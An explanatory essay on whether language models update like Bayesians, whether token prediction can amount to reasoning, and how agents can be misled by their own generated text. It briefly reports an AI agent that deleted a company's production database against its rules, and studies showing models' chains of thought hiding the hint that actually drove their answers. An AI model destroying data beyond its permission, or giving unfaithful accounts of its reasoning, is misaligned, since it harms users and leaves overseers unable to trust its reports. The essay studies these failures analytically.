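Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results do falsify the hypothesis that it is exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data. It is less clear how much the long runs add, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues recognise this, so they relied mainly on short runs and removed outliers.

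A model can also fail their test while following Bayes' rule. Someone who reads a long list of tosses on a web page might reasonably expect the list to end soon, or the writer to start making the tosses up. Her forecast for the hundredth toss from now would then differ from her forecast for the next one, without breaking any rule of probability. Xie and colleagues' theory allows for this because it is about inferring the kind of document. Failing the test therefore rules out only a Bayesian model that treats the list simply as coin tosses. The model could still be a Bayesian one that treats the list as text, though that wouldn't help the drug company.

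### Small models with known right answers

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary text. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, on artificial tasks where the exact answer is known. They measured the error in bits of entropy, a measure of how uncertain a forecast is. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2.

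In one task, each number from 1 to 20 is randomly assigned a different partner, also from 1 to 20. The model receives the pairs one at a time and must predict the partner of the next number. After 16 pairs, four partners remain, so the correct forecast gives each a probability of 1/4. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, far too many to memorise. The entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's predictions was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average.

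In another task, a process moves at random among five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step. The prompt begins with the transition and emission probabilities, and the model must track which state the process is probably in. On sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error, with no jump at step 20, as strong evidence of a general procedure. The error at 50 steps is still small, though nearly 400 times the error at 20.

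A forecast can be as uncertain as it should be and still favour the wrong options, so matching the entropy isn't enough. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found them close.

They then gave the same tasks to other kinds of network. A third task tested memory by listing pairs of cues and targets in the prompt and asking the model to recall the target for a given cue.

| Network | Random pairing, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
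|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

An LSTM keeps a running summary of the input it has processed. Mamba does too, but it updates its summary in a way that depends more flexibly on the input. The MLP receives the whole context at once and has neither attention nor a running summary. The LSTM can do the pairing task because the task only requires it to store which partners are taken. It fails when it has to move probabilities between hidden states or look something up by content.

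The transformer's error of 0.049 for hidden states is about 650 times the error quoted above. The larger error comes from a model trained for the comparison, and the smaller from a different model optimised for the task. Whether transformers reach near-exact posteriors therefore depends a good deal on how they are set up. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a variant with attention switched off in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50, so a model can look Bayesian at the length it was trained on and fail badly beyond it.

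These experiments show that a transformer can learn to compute posteriors, but not that language models do. Agarwal and colleagues drew every training example from the task they later tested, so minimising the training loss meant learning both the correct prior and the correct update rule. Minimising the loss on web text doesn't guarantee that a language model learns both.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for similar behaviour in models trained on ordinary text. They do not claim that such models compute true posteriors for natural language. In one test, they wrote prompts containing up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and calculated how uncertain a Bayesian would be after reading them. The average error was 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, between 0.31 and 0.44 for three smaller models, and 0.59 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.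 These errors are large, since a fair coin toss has an entropy of only 1 bit.

They also found that one direction in the internal numbers tracked the Bayesian uncertainty in most of the models, though not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing that direction from Pythia-410M, one of the smaller models, disrupted the internal pattern without a matching loss of Bayesian-like behaviour. The direction therefore seems to reflect the uncertainty more than it drives the behaviour. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, makes a related mathematical point. Under certain assumptions, attention computes the average of a posterior distribution, but this guarantees accurate predictions only if the average keeps the information the prediction needs and the rest of the network uses it correctly.

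### What does the order of the examples cost?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, since revised), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that language models are not exchangeable, but they don't think this settles whether the models update as Bayes' rule requires. A forecaster is scored on the probabilities she gives to what happens next, so they propose measuring how much worse a model scores than a Bayesian would.

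Their measure is log loss, the same quantity that pretraining minimises. If the data follow the Bayesian's own model, the expected excess in a language model's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, added up over all the predictions. The order of the examples contributes a definite part of it:

average cost of a single order = cost of the averaged forecast + cost of using only one order

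In the two-coin example, suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.78 after HHT and 0.58 after THH. The correct forecast is 0.68 in both cases. The divergences from it are 0.038 and 0.031 bits, so using a single order adds about 0.034 bits to the expected loss on average. The average of the two forecasts is exactly 0.68, so all of this extra loss comes from sensitivity to order. Even a perfect forecaster would have an expected loss of 0.904 bits on this toss, because the coin is random.

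Chlon and colleagues measured this excess loss for two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 random symbols of two kinds, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four kinds of symbol, it was 0.039 and 0.022. These figures are for forecasts mixed with 1 per cent of a uniform distribution, to prevent probabilities near zero from causing enormous losses. The smaller model's excess loss was higher when it continued a list of number pairs that followed a noisy straight line, at 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

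A small excess over a Bayesian forecast is weak evidence of Bayesian updating if a simpler method gives nearly the same forecast. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a method that uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities, so that after three heads in a row it gives tails a probability of zero. With four kinds of symbol and only four examples, the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over orderings of the examples, were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequency method's by 0.76 bits. With 256 examples the difference was 0.001 bits. The two methods nearly agree by then, so the evidence for Bayesian behaviour comes from short prompts.

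How much the order of material in the prompt matters also depends on the task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the loss by only 0.0023. When the prompt contained retrieved passages to answer from, averaging over orders reduced the loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three figures are in natural-log units, in which a bit is 0.69. The task with retrieved passages is closer to what an agent does when it reads several files before deciding what to do.

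Log loss can also understate how much an error matters to a user. In the coin example, forecasts that were wrong by ten percentage points added about 0.03 bits to the loss. An error of that size hardly matters to someone who wants good predictions on average over thousands of texts, but it matters a great deal to someone who lets a command run only above a certain probability.

### Does this answer Falck?

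Chlon and colleagues' measurements show that a model that fails the test need not be a poor forecaster. But they do not remove the failure that Falck and colleagues found. Chlon and colleagues' main experiments score the next symbol after real data, or reorder the examples, whereas Falck and colleagues let each model write its own data and watched the forecasts drift. The excess-loss formula averages over histories that come from the actual source, so a low excess loss does not limit what happens after the hundred invented tosses that the drug company needs.

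Sensitivity to order may not be the main cause of the drift. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) reports tests on transformers trained to choose between options with unknown rewards. The standard Bayesian strategy for this problem, Thompson sampling, picks each option with the probability that it is the best. One transformer failed the martingale test in all but two of the settings. In another case, a transformer's decisions were as good as Thompson sampling's, but it had similar violations. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the order of past results could not affect the output, the models still failed the test. These are specialised networks, not language models, but the results show that removing sensitivity to order does not necessarily make a model update correctly.

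Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the martingale test on more ordinary material. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the prompt. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this drift to the warm-up period of a simulation and take the settled distribution to be the model's real belief. They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

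The accuracy figures make it hard to accept the settled distribution as the better one. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78 per cent of the time when asked once, but 50 per cent of the time when it answered repeatedly until its probabilities settled. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78 per cent and reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model to be consistent reduced the drift further, but did not reliably improve calibration. On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.194 for the fine-tuned model starting from one independently given answer, and 0.125 for the original model asked once.

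*BayesBench* (2026) tested whether models change their forecasts by the right amount. Models saw 100 tosses of a coin with heads probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and forecast the next toss as the evidence built up. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently became too confident, forecasting near 0 or 1 when the exact calculation was far from either. Larger models' forecasts differed more clearly between the three coins, but still often moved by the wrong amount.

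These tests show that "approximately Bayesian" fairly describes some short forecasts on simple data. It fits poorly with what models do over long stretches of their own output, and it leaves out the overconfidence that *BayesBench* found in larger models.

### Correct updating from the wrong starting point

If a future model passed all of these tests, its user would know that it combines evidence consistently, but not whether its conclusions are true. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5, whatever tosses it has seen, has the martingale property and ignores the order of the tosses. It is also perfectly Bayesian, with a prior so firm that no evidence can change it.

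A model with a broader prior can still go wrong if the truth is not among its hypotheses. Suppose the model considers only the two coins with heads probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but the real coin is fair and lands heads 52 times in 100 tosses. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the final odds are 4⁴, or 256:1. The model has followed Bayes' rule at every step, yet it assigns the first coin a probability above 0.99 and forecasts heads with probability 0.80. Xie and colleagues had to rule out this problem by assuming that the training distribution included the right concept.

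For the user with a full disk, the problem is more likely to be the agent's prior. Suppose that 99 per cent of folders called "cache" in the model's training texts are safe to delete, but only half of those on her machine are, because a colleague stores work there. The agent lists one such folder and finds a file that someone changed this morning, which is five times as probable if the folder is in use as if it is safe to delete. Giving that evidence the same weight in both cases, odds of 99:1 that the folder is safe fall to 19.8:1, a probability of 0.95, while odds of 1:1 fall to 1:5, a probability of 0.17. To make up for the wrong prior, she has to tell the agent about the colleague or have it check something that distinguishes the two cases much more sharply than a date does.

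A failure is easier to act on. If the agent's verdict on the folder changes when she shuffles a file listing whose order means nothing, part of the verdict depends on the order. She can ask again with several orders and average the answers. She can't do this with a log, because the order of events is part of the evidence. If the verdict changes after the agent has written a page of guesses about what the files might contain, she should discard the guesses and have it open the files. The agent's own commands also end up in the text it reads, and they are a different kind of evidence.

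## Whether predicting tokens can amount to reasoning from premises

Suppose the agent opens the files and then justifies its next command by writing that the cache folder is safe to delete because no program has opened it for a year and a backup exists. Bayes' rule determines how much such evidence should change a probability, but a model could make the right change without treating anything as a reason. To reason, it would have to reach the conclusion because of those premises. Philosophers disagree about what that involves, and some of their accounts allow that a machine could do it.

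### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) lists seven kinds of process that people call inference, from working out a proof to the operations of a calculator. In the kind that matters for judging whether someone's beliefs are rational, the thinker makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion. Her belief then rests on a good or bad reason, and we can hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. We don't hold people directly responsible for how well they digest food, because they don't control it.

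His condition that the thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion is meant to explain these features. Without it, he argues, nothing separates inference from association. He imagines a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second, but the man doesn't treat his fun as evidence of the suffering.

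Boghossian says machines do not infer because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. This reason would equally exclude a program that derives theorems by strict logical rules, so it doesn't depend on token prediction. He excludes the human visual system and non-human animals on similar grounds. A language model therefore does not infer in his sense, but that leaves open whether its conclusions follow from its premises.

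He also treats the word "so" as evidence of taking. Even when people reason quickly, they can always put "so" or "therefore" before the conclusion, and he asks what else the word could signify but that they take the premises to justify the conclusion. A model also prints "so" in the right places, but it was trained on text in which people had already used the word this way, so its own use is much weaker evidence.

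### The regress

If the thinker has to infer that her premises support her conclusion, she must also take the premises of that further inference to support its conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll raised a similar problem. A thinker who accepts P, and accepts that P supports Q, still has to conclude Q, and that step looks like another inference that requires another taking.

Boghossian answers the first problem by saying that we have a vivid intellectual impression that the most basic support relations hold, rather than inferring them. For the second, he compares taking to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left, which he says controls the stroke without any inference. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the player combines this general intention with a belief that the ball is now coming to his left to form an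 intention to play a backhand now. This has the form of an inference, so the example doesn't show how to avoid one.

The regress also undermines the argument that a language model isn't reasoning because it "merely computes" its conclusions. Suppose the agent's text contains the lines "no program has opened this folder for a year" and "any folder that no program has opened for a year is safe to delete". A critic might demand a third line, stating that the first two support the conclusion that this folder is safe to delete. Even with that line added, something still has to produce the conclusion. In a person it is some process in the brain, and in a model it is the arithmetic that yields the next tokens. Every reasoner must at some point draw a conclusion without adding another premise, so the critic has to argue that the model computes its conclusion in the wrong way.

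### Accounts that ask only for the right process

Smithies thinks we can drop the taking condition, partly because young children infer without meeting it. His example is a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" On his view, inference needs only the right kind of causal dependence between the thinker's representations of the premises and of the conclusion.

One belief can cause another without the second being inferred from the first. Smithies borrows an example from John Turri, in which a brain malfunction makes a man's belief that the lettuce has wilted cause him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games, though the lettuce is not his reason for believing it. Smithies concedes that philosophers have not agreed on what kind of causation inference requires, and he doubts that anyone can define inference in simpler terms. He adds that Boghossian's account has the same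 gap, because someone could take their premises to support a conclusion and still arrive at it by association.

Toddlers and dogs fit this account more easily than language models do. The representations must belong to the thinker herself, not to one of her subsystems, and Smithies suggests that this may require her to be able to bring their contents to consciousness. She must also have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey attempts to find beliefs in models. One method is to train a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal numbers to classify statements as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on, so the probes had evidently learned to detect something other than truth. This result removes one piece of evidence that models have beliefs,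 but it doesn't show that they lack them.

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that basic inference moves between thoughts by a logical rule that applies whatever the thoughts are about. It also responds to evidence. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you have been the victim of an elaborate prank, you stop inferring "this is yellow" from "this is a banana." An association between bananas and yellow would survive the news, and weakening it would require repeated exposure to one without the other.

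On this account, the process can be entirely unconscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q". The researchers then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and this primed them for q. Flashing q did not prime them for p. An association between the two should work in both directions, whereas the rule of inference runs only from p to q.

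Researchers can look for this kind of process in a network. Millière and Buckner describe work by Wu and colleagues on a transformer trained on short symbolic programs. In a program such as a = 5, b = a, c = b, the model has to follow the chain to find the value of c. The researchers showed, by altering the model's internal numbers, that it traced such chains the same way whatever the variables and values were. It relied on shallow shortcuts early in training and developed the general method later. Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on content. They leave open whether it meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's full standard, which also requires representations built from parts the way sentences are.

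The evidence is more mixed for models trained on ordinary text. According to Millière and Buckner, G. Kim and colleagues found evidence of a general mechanism for syllogisms in language models, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network could override it when a valid conclusion was unbelievable. Lampinen and colleagues found that models, like people, reason more accurately when logic and plausibility agree. An agent with this weakness could accept a bad argument that a particular cache folder is safe to delete because cache folders usually are.

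So a language model fails Boghossian's test, and it is doubtful that it passes Smithies'. Whether it passes a test like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's depends on the task and the mechanism it has learned.

### Induction from texts

These philosophers all start from examples in which a person moves from a few premises to a conclusion. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, argues that language models perform another kind of inference, induction, which goes from many particular cases to a generalisation. Specifically, he means variational induction, in which one changes a single circumstance and observes what else changes. For example, if someone in an unfamiliar room flips one wall switch, leaves the others alone, and sees the ceiling light come on, they can infer that the switch affects the light.

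In a language model, the circumstances are the tokens so far, with their positions, and the outcome is the next token. In "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", both "dog" and "German" matter to "Hund". Pietsch shows how a single unit in a network could register such a combination:

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here x₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if not, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second. The function f is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Training can in principle find weights like these and build more complicated conditions from them in later layers. Pietsch also points out that developers remove duplicate passages from training data and seek out varied sources, which would be odd if models learned mainly from repetition.

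The argument works well for training, which does generalise from a sample of texts. The comparison with switches is less exact than it seems, because the method requires every other relevant circumstance to stay fixed, and ordinary text rarely contains two passages that differ in a single word. Pietsch counts randomised trials as a statistical version of the method, but in those trials the experimenter assigns the treatment at random, and nobody assigned the words in the training text that way.

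In a footnote that matters for agents, Pietsch concedes that deriving the next token's probabilities is strictly a deductive step once the model and the input are given. He calls prediction inductive because he counts the whole process, starting from the training texts. When the agent concludes that the folder is safe, the induction happened months earlier and concerned which words follow which. The model is now only calculating with fixed weights. The probabilities follow deductively from the weights and the input, but the folder's safety does not follow that way from the contents of the log.

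### "Just a next-token predictor"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptical view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A stochastic parrot stitches together pieces of language according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to what they mean. Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue in *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models* (2025) that models generate text from learned associations and only appear to perform abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to an explanation of it. They add that interface design often reinforces this appearance.

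A blunter, popular version of the argument appears in the forum thread *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about an agent that deleted a company's database and then listed the rules it had broken. One participant objected that a token-predicting chat model "has no capacity for reasoning" and compared the confession to one from a tarot deck.

A stronger sceptical argument is that people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, and a system trained to match their texts will produce more of it whether or not it reasons. Fluent argument in the output is therefore poor evidence of reasoning. Better evidence requires problems whose familiar wording suggests a wrong answer, and models have often failed on those. Millière and Buckner cite models that could solve advanced mathematics problems but failed on variations of the trick question about whether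 a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

McCoy and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-4 by having it decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It was right 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was likely English text, and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. The rule was the same in both cases, so something besides the rule was affecting the answers. The group later tested o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than GPT-4, but still did best when the correct answer was probable text. Both models are now well out of date, so these results do not show how large the effect is in current ones.

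These failures show that a model's success on familiar problems can have the wrong source. The "just a next-token predictor" argument tries to reach a stronger conclusion without testing anything:

1. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token.
2. Therefore, predicting the next token is all that the trained model does.
3. Predicting the next token is not reasoning.
4. Therefore, the trained model does not reason.

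The first premise is false of current chatbots, because developers also train them on rewards for whole responses. Even for a model that has had only pretraining, the second line doesn't follow from the first. Millière and Buckner call this error the redescription fallacy, which is treating the objective a system was trained on as a full description of what the system does. The third line also confuses a task with a method. A program can predict the word after "nine plus nine makes" by recalling the sentence or by adding.

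Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes this point by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a mathematics problem is not thinking about either. He also describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The network represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space and compares it with the line's expected length by something like a rotation, a method nobody could have worked out from the training objective.

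This defeats the argument from the objective, but it doesn't show that models reason. Evolution can produce rigid responses as well as flexible ones. In a passage that Boghossian discusses, Hilary Kornblith describes how a frog will suck up a piece of birdshot rolled past it as if it were a fly, and will keep doing so with each new piece. The piping plover, by contrast, feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it has found that animal harmless. Alexander's evidence is a clever way of counting characters, and he goes further than it supports when he says that the structures built by training, in AIs as in people, look like "good, normal thinking".

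*Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) notes that the network uses its computation on each token to predict all the later tokens in the passage, so training favours computations that will be useful further on. It also argues that after enough reinforcement learning (training on rewards), there is no meaningful sense in which the model is trying to predict any specific token. The second claim is a fair description of what the model is trained to do, but it leaves open how the model does it, because a reward for correct answers also strengthens any shortcut that happens to produce them.

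A reader's comment beneath the essay makes a more defensible sceptical argument. The reader suggests that people who call models next-token predictors know about reinforcement learning, and mean that many of the models' shortcomings come from how large a part next-token prediction plays in their development. One example is that models' skills are strong where training data is plentiful and weak elsewhere. This is a claim about performance, which researchers can test one task at a time.

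### Looking inside

Rhyme is a good test of whether a model prepares for anything beyond the next word. A model that writes a line without first writing out its reasoning can't go back and change it, so it has to prepare for the rhyme before it reaches the last word. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that the network represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

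This is strong evidence because the researchers changed "rabbit" in the model's internal numbers, and the line changed to fit. If they had only found it there, it might have had no influence on the words. So a language model's computation is not limited to the word immediately ahead. But "rabbit" here is a goal for the end of a line, not a premise, and preparing for a rhyme doesn't involve drawing a conclusion from evidence.

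A model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello comes closer to reasoning from premises. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers. When the researchers flipped the colour of one square in that representation, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. We expect something similar of a reasoner, whose conclusion should change when a premise does. Later work suggests, however, that the model relies on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, and there is no evidence that it plays out sequences of future moves to find a good one.

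Such experiments can determine whether a particular representation affects a particular output. They provide much less evidence about a long task in which an agent reads twenty files, because nobody has traced a computation of that size from beginning to end.

### A valid derivation and a faithful account

Developers now train leading models to write out a chain of thought, the working that comes before the answer. This helps because a single pass through the network allows only a limited number of steps in sequence, and a model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later passes.

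People also write down the steps of a long proof and look them over because, as Boghossian notes, we cannot keep them all in mind. Each step a person writes is a key part of what produces the next, but Millière and Buckner warn that this need not be true of a model. They cite studies by Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues in which the logical validity of the written steps was surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer was correct. Models could even perform better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps, so in those cases the extra text evidently helped in some way other than by being a sound argument.

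Whether the conclusion follows from the steps in the chain of thought is therefore a separate question from whether those steps led the model to it.

In mathematics, a program can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or established results. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Some came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. A proof that Lean accepts is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but she can do that without deciding whether the model reasons.

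A proof that Lean accepts doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to it, because Lean checks only the finished argument, not how the model found it. The model may have found the proof by insight, by imitating a similar proof or by trying thousands of variations.

To answer the second question, researchers have to change the model's input and see how its answer changes. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. Sometimes adding the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The rest of the time, the model gave other grounds for its answer. Newer models may do better or worse, but a reader can't tell which from the chain of thought alone, because an unfaithful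 account can be plausible.

Smithies notes that people, too, sometimes act for one reason while believing they act for another, and that psychologists have found such rationalisation to be common. So an inaccurate account of one's reasons doesn't prove that one had none. The account does need checking, and a model's user can check it in a way that isn't possible with a person, by running the model again on the same text with one fact changed.

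### The stated reason for a deletion

The agent said that the folder was safe to delete because no program had opened it for a year and a backup existed. For this one deletion, the user can treat those words as an argument and check it herself. She can look up when programs last opened the files and have a program compare the folder with the backup. If both premises are true, she still has to decide whether they are enough, since a backup on the same disk would be little help if the disk failed. She can do all this without knowing how the model arrived at the command, just as a mathematician can rely on a checked proof without knowing how its author found it.

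How the model arrived at the command matters if she is considering letting it delete other folders unsupervised. If the name "cache" was enough to produce the command, and the sentence about the backup merely accompanied it, the agent will delete the next cache folder whether or not there is a backup. To find out, she can run the task several times with the backup missing and the delete tool disconnected. If the command keeps appearing, the backup was not necessary to the decision, whatever the agent wrote. If it disappears, she has some evidence that the backup made a difference, though only for folders much like this one.

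The user can also challenge the agent's reason directly. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes a standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means taking on a commitment. Someone who has given a reason can lose the right to it when a conflicting fact comes up, and must then repair or withdraw it. If the user tells the agent that the backup is corrupt, and the agent apologises but issues the same command, it has withdrawn what it said without changing what it does.

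An explanation written after the event is even weaker evidence. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model produces new text from the record of the session, which may not contain whatever led it to issue the command. Alexander similarly notes that nobody could discover Claude's curves for line breaks by asking it in a chat. The agent in the forum thread may well have listed the broken rules correctly, which anyone with the rules and the log could verify. Another participant defended the word "confess" on roughly those grounds. But a correct list doesn't explain why the agent broke the rules or give any assurance that it will follow them next time.

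## Why predicting an action differs from taking it

An agent's record of a session contains both the output of its tools and the sentences and commands the agent wrote itself. The model predicts the next token from all of it. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 DeepMind report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, argues that a predictor used this way draws false conclusions from its own choices, even if it has learned its training data perfectly.

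### A prize and a frog

Their example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from a long record of her games, which lists the box she opened in each game and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand.

| Where the prize is (not in the record) | Box the expert opens | What she finds | Share of games |
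|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 1/2 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 1/2 |

Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box that someone opens. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

and so P(prize | A = 1) = 1. This forecast is right every time, because she would not have opened box 1 unless the prize was there.

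Now the model plays in her place. It has no information about the prize, so it samples a box from its forecast of what she would do, which gives each box a probability of 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. The program adds "box 1" to the record, and the model forecasts what is inside by the same formula as before. It gives the prize a probability of 1, as it would have after picking box 2, but it will find the frog in half of its games.

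The mistake is to condition on the choice, as if the model had watched an expert make it. The choice was an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it, and the notation for this is do(A = 1). A coin picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so 1/2 replaces the expert's 1 and 0 in the formula:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

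The two answers differ because the prize's location determines both which box the expert opens and what that box contains. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. The expert's choice is a clue to the location because the location caused it, but the location has no effect on the coin flip. Ortega and colleagues call the model's false certainty a self-delusion.

One can't tell from the record which calculation is right. If a stagehand always hid the prize in whichever box the player had picked, the record would look the same, but opening box 1 would guarantee a prize. To work out the effect of an intervention, one has to know what causes what. The problem also arises if the expert is right only nine times in ten. Conditioning then gives the prize a probability of 0.9, while the correct figure for the coin is still 0.5.

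A second example in the paper shows why the model may not correct its mistake, even though what it finds in the box is real evidence. The best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best but is careless, playing it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But a model that conditions on its own play also counts that play as evidence, as if an expert had made it. An expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, so the odds double each time the model plays machine 3 and loses (6 × 1/3 = 2).

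Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method, and machine 1 was the best machine in all of them. When the model conditioned on its own plays, it chose machine 3 for 19 of the 20 plays in one run, though that machine paid out only five times. In another run it settled mostly on machine 2, and in the third it happened to find machine 1. When the model treated its past plays as interventions, it had moved to machine 1 by the end of all three runs. Three runs would prove little alone, but the doubling explains why the model got stuck on machine 3.

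### A sentence about a volume

In a conversation, a language model's actions are the tokens it generates, and its observations are the tokens from users and tools. The hidden variable is whatever the people who wrote the training text knew but didn't write down.

In a hypothetical case, an agent is clearing out storage in a company's cloud account. The company tests changes in staging, a copy of its system, before making them in production, the live system that customers use. The agent comes to a volume, a unit of disk storage. Half of the volumes with similar names belong only to staging, and staging and production share the other half.

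Engineers who write "this volume belongs only to staging" in a log have usually checked. Suppose they write it for 90 per cent of the volumes that belong only to staging and 2 per cent of those that don't. Someone who gave the sentence a 0.5 probability of being true should raise that to 0.98 after reading it in an engineer's log.

The agent hasn't looked anything up, but such sentences are common at this point in a log, so it writes one with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46. If, a few steps later, the model gives that sentence in the record as much weight as one written by an engineer, it will produce the command to delete the volume as if the risk were 2 per cent, when the risk is still 50 per cent.

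A milder form of the error can occur when the agent has looked at some evidence. If it read an old configuration file and concluded from it that the volume belonged to staging, the conclusion adds no evidence beyond the file, and a model that counts both as evidence counts the file twice.

It is unclear whether real models make this mistake. Chat software marks which parts of a conversation the model wrote, so training could teach a model to give its own statements less weight. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a token the model generated and the same token from another source as different symbols, each trained separately. But the example responses that developers use in post-training could teach a model to give its own statements more weight, because they appear in the model's part of the conversation and may come from people who had checked their facts.

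### If nothing is hidden

If the record shows where the prize is, the choice of box adds no information about it, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues think many real tasks are close to this, because the observations reveal so much that the model's own choices have a negligible effect. In the cloud account, a current and complete list of the systems that use the volume would be enough to make the two forecasts match. A later sentence about which systems use the volume should not change the forecast, whether it agrees with the list or contradicts it.

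The training text also has to include the information its writers acted on. An engineer's log may contain every command she ran but not the dashboard she was watching or what a colleague had told her. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves how much can be missing from such a record. The paper is about robot controllers that learn from demonstrations, but its examples require only actions and outcomes, so they also apply to commands in a log.

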